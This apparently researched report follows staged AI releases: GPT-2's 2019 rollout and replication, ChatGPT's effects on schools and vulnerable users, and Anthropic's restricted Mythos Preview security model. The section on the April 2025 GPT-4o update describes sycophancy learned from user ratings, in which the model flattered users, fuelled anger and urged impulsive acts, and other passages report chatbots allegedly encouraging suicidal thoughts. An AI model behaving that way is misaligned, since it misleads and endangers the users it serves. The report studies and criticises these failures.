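| February | 124 million | 8% | A list of possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Readers found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse, and rivals had released larger models |

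OpenAI's early announcements gave the two smaller sizes as 117 million and 345 million.

In May OpenAI said that it decided when to release a larger model by considering how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, how much human work this took, whether others would soon publish something similar, how much demand there was for good uses, and whether there were signs of misuse. In August it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to release the largest one. But it never said how much misuse, or which finding, would be enough to change the plan.

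Each step was also permanent. These were open-weight releases, so OpenAI could cancel the next one but could not take back the last.

### What the partners found

OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the full model before releasing it to the public. Cornell University studied whether people believed its writing, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise text from versions of GPT-2 trained further on a specialised subject.

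In one Cornell experiment, 72 per cent of a group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the best of GPT-2's attempts, as a propagandist would, so the result measured what a person could do with the model rather than what it could do alone. When OpenAI announced the release of a larger model, it said that findings like this had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

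Researchers at Cornell later asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. This was partly sensible because the 774-million-parameter model was already public, so withholding the full one would have prevented little extra harm. But a developer that compares each model only with the one before can justify almost any release by making the steps small enough. Somebody also has to judge whether the total harm is acceptable, and nobody could determine that from the scores for the last two models.

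The Middlebury researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that each could produce propaganda for its ideology. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but not how many would do so.

OpenAI also worked on detection. In May it published about 250,000 text samples from each of the four model sizes at each sampling setting, including the two sizes it had not yet released. This let outside researchers start building detectors for the full model six months before the public could run it. It was one of the better uses of the delay, since a defence that takes months to develop is most useful if work on it starts before the attack is possible.

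The detectors were not good enough, however. OpenAI's own detector identified about 95 per cent of text from the full model, but the company thought a working system might need accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day and GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of the GPT-2 posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 genuine ones. At 99.9 per cent, it would wrongly flag 990. The US Office of Technology Assessment had found the same problem with polygraph screening.

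OpenAI released its detector in November to help researchers, although it knew that attackers could use the tool to practise avoiding detection. It also published an account of the model's biases concerning gender, race and religion, and called for common standards for studying such biases.

### Talk of misuse, but little action

OpenAI monitored online forums for signs that people were planning to misuse GPT-2. By November it had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The people discussing misuse also seemed to know little about machine learning.

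OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the release that state-backed groups were harder to observe. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to discuss its plans on a public forum, and OpenAI could not see how the agency used the model after downloading it. The monitoring was therefore much better at finding amateurs than professionals. It could rule out obvious, widespread abuse of GPT-2, but not all abuse.

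The nine months with little apparent misuse of GPT-2 were also weak evidence about whether people would misuse later models. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. A spammer in 2019 had little reason to learn to run a model that needed several attempts to produce one good paragraph, when copying and pasting was easier.

OpenAI's warning looks like a false alarm if it is read as being about GPT-2 alone. But OpenAI had expressed concern about large language models in general, and most of the misuses it listed later became common. The FBI warned about AI-written phishing in December 2024, five years and ten months after OpenAI's warning.

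### How much time the delay bought

Other people soon reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, then a student, described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* how he had built his own version by June 2019 on specialised Google chips, despite poor documentation and much trial and error. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model.

Several other developers also withheld large models. The AI company Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar system, Grover, and withheld its large versions. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a small version of its text generator and pointed out that it was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. OpenAI's example probably influenced these decisions, since OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and the Grover team had explicitly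 adopted a similar approach.

But this restraint was voluntary, and it took only one group to end it. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, and two colleagues published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica that anyone could download. They pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being difficult to replicate. They had also rebuilt the training data that OpenAI was withholding. Four years later, people were still downloading that dataset almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

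A full-size model was therefore delayed by about six months, not nine. By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI published its full-size model mainly to give later developers a complete example of a staged release.

Companies and researchers made some use of the time. OpenAI began a project on publication rules with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits, and wrote a standard legal agreement for sharing unreleased models. Governments did much less. In OpenAI's published timeline of events from February to August, the only one involving a government was OpenAI's own testimony to Congress in June about AI-generated media. The German parliament commissioned its study of language models only in February 2023, four years after OpenAI had asked governments to start monitoring the technology.

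OpenAI changed its own practice after GPT-2. It offered GPT-3 through an API in 2020 and did not publish another open-weight language model for more than five years. In April 2025 its chief operating officer, quoted by Willison (2025), said the company was planning to release another, its "first since GPT-2".

### The prediction about easier tools

In 2019, using GPT-2 properly required some programming skill. OpenAI predicted that better tools would let more people use language models, including less skilled attackers.

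In May 2019 an engineer, Adam King, launched Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could type a sentence and read GPT-2's continuation. Six months later, OpenAI still had no evidence of actual misuse. An easy interface was apparently not enough to lead to misuse while the model's writing was so unreliable.

GPT-3 wrote much better than GPT-2 and was easier to use through the API that OpenAI began offering to selected developers in June 2020. By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). This supports the prediction, but not conclusively, because GPT-3 was also a stronger model and ran on OpenAI's computers, where the company could see misuse that it would have missed with GPT-2.

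The kind of misuse surprised OpenAI more than the amount. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had expected propagandists to want long articles, so it limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. OpenAI later relaxed the limit for a few customers and found that it had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts promoting misleading material might be a greater danger than long articles.

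This is good evidence for learning by doing, because OpenAI was wrong about how people would misuse the model and corrected its view by watching them. But its February 2019 list already included spam and abusive content, so deployment mainly taught OpenAI which of the harms it had named were common. DeepMind's unranked 2021 list needed the same kind of information.

### The dispute in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI reinterpreted its 2019 caution over releasing GPT-2 as a product of its old belief that artificial general intelligence would arrive as a sudden jump. In the first version of the text, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI called this caution "disproportionate" to the model's apparent power. It later changed the phrase to "outsized caution". In both versions, OpenAI treated the GPT-2 release as an example of the approach that iterative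 deployment had replaced.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He also denied that anyone had based the decision on a theory of sudden progress.

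Brundage was defending his own work, since he co-wrote the February 2019 announcement, but the announcement supports his account of the motive. It lists spam, impersonation and fake news as reasons for caution and does not mention a sudden jump to general intelligence. His claim that the whole release was consistent with iterative deployment is weaker, because OpenAI did not commit to a staged release until May. For the first three months, its approach was closer to withholding a model and waiting to see what happened.

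The argument affects who has to prove what before the next release. Brundage feared that OpenAI was treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and he called this a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI. Every uneventful release becomes a reason to be less careful next time if the caution over GPT-2 was needless, but not if it was a reasonable response to uncertainty, because a careful developer should expect some releases to be uneventful.

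The second interpretation is more convincing. Nobody knew in February 2019 how people would use the model, and a nine-month delay was a small sacrifice compared with the possible harm. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the concerns look silly only in hindsight. But he overstates his case when he says that OpenAI tested its theory while it could still turn the model off. OpenAI could turn off GPT-3, but not a model that people had already downloaded. His own distinction between open and closed iterative deployment explains the problem. A developer can take more risks with a closed model because it has more ways to respond if something goes wrong.

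Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. The last step of GPT-2's release met this condition, since the full model was only slightly more convincing than the one before. Trager doubted that OpenAI's later systems would be so similar to their predecessors. OpenAI repeated in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that experience had reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

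### Who should decide on the next step?

In 2019, OpenAI chose its own research partners, decided what their results meant and set the date of each release. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models proposed giving outsiders more power. They called on developers to adopt norms for building, auditing and releasing models, with legal requirements to support them.

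Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, proposed a review board with members from universities, industry and civil society. A researcher who wanted to test whether an unreleased model reveals private information from its training data, for example, would send the board a two- or three-page proposal explaining what access she needed and how she would prevent harm. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would consider it, and the board would recommend approval, rejection or delay. The developer would make the final decision, but everyone could see if it had ignored the board's recommendation.

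This board would have been useful for choosing GPT-2's research partners. It would not have decided when the public got the model, because Liang and colleagues limited their plan to research access and excluded product launches. It also had no veto, which Collingridge thought competing interest groups should have. For public releases, Liang and colleagues' more useful idea was to make each expansion of access depend on conditions set beforehand, such as a minimum study period and a safety standard the model must pass. OpenAI allowed time for study in 2019 but had no such safety standard.

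Later proposals relied more on governments. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommended that developers test a model through staged release before making it open, and that governments consider compulsory audits so that developers could not choose only friendly auditors.

Companies still make most of these decisions themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 developers. Nine scored 10 per cent or less for oversight by a risk committee of the board of directors, and in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to release a model. OpenAI scored 90 per cent, because a board committee can review release decisions and the board can reverse them. But its directors are part of the company, whereas the Stanford researchers wanted a board that also represented universities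 and civil society. Only Anthropic clearly had an oversight body outside its board.

An independent board with a veto over OpenAI could have delayed the November release of GPT-2, but by then the Brown students' replica had been public for over two months. A board would need authority over every group able to build the same model to protect the time that a staged release is meant to provide, and in 2019 two graduate students and their colleagues could build it.

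## ChatGPT: how schools and legislators responded to a public release

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free to anyone who opened an account. Pupils were soon handing in essays it had written. Some users came to treat it as a confidant, including a few who later died by suicide. Schools had to deal with the essays, and courts, legislators and OpenAI had to deal with the harm to vulnerable users.

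### Was ChatGPT a staged release?

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT "the latest step" in its iterative deployment. It said that experience with GPT-3 and Codex, a programming model, had helped it reduce harmful and untruthful answers. Developers had been using GPT-3 since 2020. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, OpenAI gave them another model from ChatGPT's series, GPT-3.5, in the same week that it released ChatGPT. ChatGPT was therefore a fairly small step in capability.

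The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December and 100 million by the end of January, according to ITIF's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok’s or Instagram’s* (2023). Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, considered this growth exceptional but found that the game Pokémon GO had grown faster, contrary to many reports that ChatGPT had set a record.

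OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to spread so quickly. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), staff bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It passed a million users in five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not know that the launch had happened. Because OpenAI underestimated the scale of this step more than tenfold, it cannot have fitted the step to what society could absorb.

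The earlier stage also involved the wrong users, since developers building products on GPT-3 could teach OpenAI about spam but not much about homework. The limitations OpenAI listed when it launched ChatGPT were mostly faults in the answers, such as false statements and wordiness, and cheating becomes more attractive as those faults disappear.

Schools had about two and a half years between GPT-3's limited release in June 2020 and the technology's widespread use, but only two months of that came after the release of ChatGPT, the first version that a 14-year-old was likely to use.

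### Schools block ChatGPT, then change their minds

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022. New York City, the largest school district in the United States, followed in early January, about five weeks after the release. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

New York City's restriction on ChatGPT in schools was narrower than the word "ban" suggests. The city added ChatGPT to a list of restricted websites that also included YouTube and Netflix, and schools could ask for access. The restriction covered only the district's devices and networks, so pupils could still use ChatGPT to write essays at home.

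David Banks, the schools chancellor, reversed the policy in May 2023. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* (2023), he wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked how generative AI could help teachers and pupils. His staff had talked to technology companies and to teachers already using generative AI. At one middle school in Queens, pupils were checking ChatGPT's answers for accuracy and debating the ethics of AI. In August, Los Angeles said it was also considering a more permissive policy.

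New York had learned from ChatGPT's use, but mainly about what enthusiastic teachers could do with it. Nobody had yet run a good experiment on whether pupils with chatbots learned more or less than other pupils, so the city had about as little evidence for lifting the restriction as it had had for imposing it.

### Use grew faster than rules

RAND, an American research organisation, has surveyed schools about AI since 2023. Its surveys asked different groups different questions, so they show only a rough trend.

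| Survey | Respondents | Use of AI | Rules or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 1,020 teachers and 231 school districts | 18% of teachers used it for teaching | 60% of districts planned to have trained teachers by summer 2024 |
| 2025 | More than 16,000 students, parents, teachers and school leaders | 53% of teachers used it | 45% of principals reported a policy on AI |
| December 2025 | 1,214 students, from middle school to college | 62% used it for homework | About 1 in 3 middle and high school students reported a schoolwide rule |

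The 2023 figure overstates how many teachers were using chatbots, because *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) defined AI broadly enough to include learning platforms that schools had bought years earlier. Of the teachers who used AI, 53 per cent used a chatbot every week, which is about one in ten of all teachers. District leaders told the researchers that they were focusing more on getting teachers to use AI than on rules for pupils, because they thought AI would make teachers' work easier.

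Districts also fell behind their own plans. RAND's next survey found that 48 per cent had trained teachers by autumn 2024, although 60 per cent had intended to do so by that summer. Education Week (2025) reported RAND's projection that nearly all low-poverty districts would have trained teachers by autumn 2025, compared with six in ten high-poverty districts.

Between May and December 2025, the share of high school pupils using AI for homework rose from 49 to 63 per cent, and the share of middle school pupils from 30 to 46 per cent, according to K-12 Dive. Yet in the larger 2025 survey, more than 80 per cent of students said that no teacher had explicitly taught them how to use AI for schoolwork, and only 34 per cent of teachers reported a policy on AI and academic integrity (eSchool News, *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?*, 2026).

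A written policy is also of limited use if nobody understands it. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) reported figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that four in five American students used AI for schoolwork, while half of schools still had no policy. In another 2026 survey, 58 per cent of teachers had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback, and most existing guidance was informal (Education Week, 2026). In England, only 2 per cent of schools had a formal AI strategy, according to a study reported by Hale (2026), although a strategy is more ambitious than a rule about homework.

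By October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, two American states required schools to write AI policies, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025).

### Does ChatGPT harm learning?

In RAND's December 2025 survey, 67 per cent of students said using AI more for schoolwork harms critical thinking, according to MeriTalk's *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules* (2026). Heather Schwartz of RAND told Education Week that the students' belief "isn't proof" of harm, but that a handful of studies suggested AI was acting as a crutch.

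In the best-known of the controlled experiments, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, 2024). One group practised mathematics with their usual books and notes, another with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third with a chatbot that the researchers and teachers had set up to give hints instead of answers. On the practice problems, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with only books, and pupils with the hint-giving chatbot scored 127 per cent higher.

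All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used only books. Those who had practised with hints did about as well as the books-only group. The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

A well-designed chatbot can do better than that. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues taught 194 physics students at Harvard one lesson in class and another through an AI tutor built for the course. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. Both experiments were short, however, so they don't show what happens to children who use chatbots throughout their schooling.

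The Turkish result counts against the idea that deployment reveals harm. The pupils could not have reported the problem, because they had not noticed it. OpenAI's records of their conversations would have shown satisfied users solving more problems correctly. Only a comparison with pupils who had no chatbot revealed the loss, and it required one school and four lessons rather than 100 million users. OpenAI or an education ministry could have run such a trial before the public release.

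In July 2025, 32 months after the launch, OpenAI changed the product in a way that fits these findings. It added a "study mode" that guides pupils with questions, though they can turn it off.

### Can schools still go back?

New York City tightened its rules again in 2026. In March it proposed guidelines that left most decisions about pupils' use of AI to individual teachers. Parents objected, and the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". On 2 September the city banned AI tools for pupils up to eighth grade (about age 14) for one school year. High schools could use a limited set of approved tools. The ban affects nearly 600,000 pupils, according to News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026).

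Los Angeles went further in the same week, blocking generative AI on school devices for a year for all of its roughly 378,000 pupils. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reported that this surprised even the school board. The district had first imposed a block in 2022, but in March 2024 it launched its own AI assistant for pupils, which later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

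Schools can therefore still reverse their own use of AI, but the entrenchment that Collingridge described has made this harder than it was in 2023. New York could restrict ChatGPT that year by adding one website to a list. In 2026, officials had to disable AI features in 38 programs that schools already used, and they did not at first say which ones. Neither district can stop pupils from using chatbots on their own phones.

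New York exempted high school pupils from its new restrictions, even though they use AI for homework more than younger pupils do. Martina Meijer, a teacher who campaigned for the ban, told Mills Rodrigo that it should include high schools because teenagers might use chatbots as "free therapy".

A one-year pause could help a district learn, but only if someone collects data. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that city officials admitted they had little hard data on how much AI their schools were using. Campaigners who welcomed the ban complained that the city had no measures for evaluating AI tools. Not all parents want a ban. Rubin's *Survey* reports that in a national survey in September 2026, 77 per cent wanted schools to teach children to use AI effectively.

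### Early warnings and the first deaths

Concern about attachment to chatbots long predates ChatGPT. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. DeepMind's 2021 list of risks included emotional reliance. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis.

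| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | A Belgian newspaper, *La Libre*, reports the suicide of a man who had talked for weeks to a chatbot on the app Chai |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who used the companion service Character.AI, dies by suicide |
| August 2024 | OpenAI names emotional reliance as a risk of its model GPT-4o |
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sues Character.AI |
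| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user in California, dies by suicide |
| 24–28 April 2025 | OpenAI releases a version of GPT-4o that flatters users, then begins to withdraw it |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | OpenAI announces parental controls and tests sending sensitive conversations to other models |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT and estimates how many users are in distress; California passes a law on companion chatbots |
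| January 2026 | California's law takes effect; Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia and other families |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

These cases do not establish how far the chatbots caused the deaths. The Belgian man was already very anxious about climate change, and the report relied on his widow's account and the record of his conversations. Raine's parents said that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts over several months, and OpenAI denied responsibility. But the Belgian report and the earlier warnings were reason enough to start investigating the risk without first settling the cause of any one death.

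### Why OpenAI released a flattering model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a harmful update to GPT-4o passed its tests. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It praised them excessively, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

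After a model's initial training, OpenAI trains it further by scoring its answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change looked good separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery under control.

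Researchers had already described much of this mechanism. Eighteen months before the update, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. A company that trains a model on users' approval should therefore expect some flattery.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of behaviour and ability, which generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users and some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

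It then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. This small staged deployment gave a misleading result. Users liked the new version, which was unsurprising because its fault was that it pleased them. A larger trial with the same measures would probably have produced the same result with greater statistical certainty.

Several of the expert testers who talked to OpenAI's model before its release said that it "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from users than to the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

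The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure affected many people.

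This was the fifth major update in less than a year, and OpenAI had expected its effects to be subtle. Releasing often and changing little each time, as Trager advised, did not prevent the problem, but it gave OpenAI a recent version to go back to. The company promised to block future releases over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics looked good, to test for sycophancy, and sometimes to offer a new version to volunteers first.

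OpenAI quickly withdrew the April update, which had made the model worse, but this did not solve the larger problem. Raine had died almost two weeks before the update came out, so it could not have contributed to his death. The withdrawal restored the earlier model, which his parents would later blame.

### What OpenAI found when it counted

On the day Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Most ordinary tests use short conversations. A week later, OpenAI announced parental controls in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It also began moving individual messages on emotional subjects to models designed to handle them more carefully, according to a statement from its head of ChatGPT quoted by Willison (2025). On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model.

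OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of distress in a given week. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so even small percentages represented many people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
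|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and the estimates are uncertain, partly because OpenAI's detection raises false alarms, as polygraph screening does.

The figures also do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and some may have found it helpful to talk to one. To find out whether ChatGPT harms its users, researchers would have to compare them with similar non-users or follow the same people over time. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab took a first step in March 2025, when they published a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may also choose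 to use it more.

OpenAI estimated that the October update had reduced unsatisfactory answers in these areas by 65 to 80 per cent. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared answers to difficult conversations found a smaller improvement of 39 to 52 per cent, although they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than its immediate predecessor. They disagreed about roughly a quarter of the answers. The update probably helped, but these figures measure only the quality of ChatGPT's answers, not their effects on users.

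OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models, more than 14 months after it named emotional reliance as a risk of GPT-4o in August 2024.

Removing GPT-4o took longer still. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some of them clearly attached to the old model, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. It finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI could always switch the model off, but users' emotional reliance on it had made that harder to do.

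### Lawsuits and laws

Garcia's case tested whether a chatbot company could be liable for a user's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Character.AI was responsible. The ruling still gave other companies a reason to be careful, and families brought seven more cases against OpenAI in November 2025.

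Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's bill, SB 243, in January 2025, and the governor signed it on 13 October. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. A similar New York law took effect in November 2025.

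California's governor signed the milder of two bills on companion chatbots. He vetoed the other, which would have kept the chatbots from children unless they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm, because he feared it might amount to a complete ban for minors. The law he signed deals best with the harm that the lawsuits had made visible, a user in crisis who needs a referral, and does less for someone who slowly withdraws from friends and family. It is also unclear how much the reminders help. OpenAI had introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions, but its published results do not measure their effect.

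### How long each response took

Garcia's lawsuit of 22 October 2024 is a reasonable starting point for measuring every response time, because it set out a detailed case in public and was widely covered.

| Who responded | Response | Months after Garcia's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Judge allows most of the case to proceed, May 2025 | 7 |
| OpenAI | Update to ChatGPT's default model, October 2025 | 11 |
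| California legislature | Law signed, October 2025 | Almost 12 |
| Character.AI | End of open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 | 13 |
| California legislature | Law in force, January 2026 | 14 |
| Court | Settlement agreed, January 2026 | 14 |

By this measure, OpenAI made its main update ten days before California's governor signed the law, a surprisingly small lead for a company that can change its product overnight.

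The comparison is a little unfair to both companies. OpenAI already trained its models to direct suicidal users to crisis helplines, and Garcia sued a different company, Character.AI, which announced some safety measures the same day. OpenAI updated the model 38 days after the Raine lawsuit. However, that update came 30 months after the Belgian report of March 2023, and California's law came into force 33 months after the report.

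OpenAI responded to the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. That problem came from a recent update, and the old version was still available. OpenAI took much longer to respond to problems with how people had come to use the product as a whole.

### Who could see the harm

Anyone with a ChatGPT account could see the flattery. Users posted ridiculous examples online, and OpenAI's monitoring also showed the problem within two days. This episode is the strongest evidence in ChatGPT's history that deployment reveals harms quickly.

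Conversations about suicide were private, and OpenAI held the records. Raine's parents discovered what their son had been writing only after his death. OpenAI first published an estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning almost 35 months after ChatGPT's release and two months after the parents sued. The estimate covered a typical week in 2025 and included no figures for earlier years, so outsiders could not tell whether the problem was growing.

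OpenAI itself may not have known much sooner. It wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. OpenAI had the records, but somebody had to decide what to look for in them. It could have used the 2021 list of risks and Østergaard's warning to decide what to count in 2023.

California's law will make some of this information public. From July 2027, companies that offer companion chatbots must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. The law's definition of a companion chatbot probably includes ChatGPT, which by then will have been public for more than four and a half years.

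## Claude Mythos Preview: early access for software defenders in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. It designed the programme, called Project Glasswing, to give these organisations time to repair their software before other developers built equally capable models. By contrast, OpenAI had been surprised by how fast ChatGPT spread.

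### Why Anthropic withheld the model

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider crash it, steal data or take control of it. Finding a serious one in well-tested software used to take a skilled person weeks. Mythos Preview was much better at this work than earlier models because of its general skill at reasoning about code, though Anthropic had not trained it specially for the task.

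In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and feared that some would release them carelessly. In May it added that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model.

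A company also gets publicity by calling its own model too dangerous to release. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, acknowledged this but thought the caution was justified. He found that the developers had fixed the OpenBSD flaw on 25 March and confirmed that the code was about 27 years old. The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

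Government tests mostly support Anthropic on this point. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level hacking exercises set by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. No model could solve these exercises a year earlier. Mythos Preview also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. In American government tests on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7.

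Schneier's complaint about secrecy was stronger. Anthropic withheld the details of most of the flaws because publishing them would have helped attackers, so outsiders could not check its findings. It published a short code computed from each report, which would let anyone confirm later that Anthropic had not altered the report, but the code could not show whether the flaw was real.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

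A flaw that an AI model reports is only a candidate until somebody checks it. For open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, Anthropic usually sent candidates to one of six outside security firms. The firm tried to reproduce the problem, judged how severe it was and wrote a report for the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers then had to write and publish a patch. A hospital or a bank was protected only once it installed the new version.

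In its May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave figures for more than 1,000 open-source projects it had scanned. The model had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. The table tracks those 6,202.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
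| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model alone had rated some of the 530 reports, because some maintainers had asked to receive findings without waiting for a check. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects, according to dashboard text that Coopersmith posted to a security mailing list (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026).

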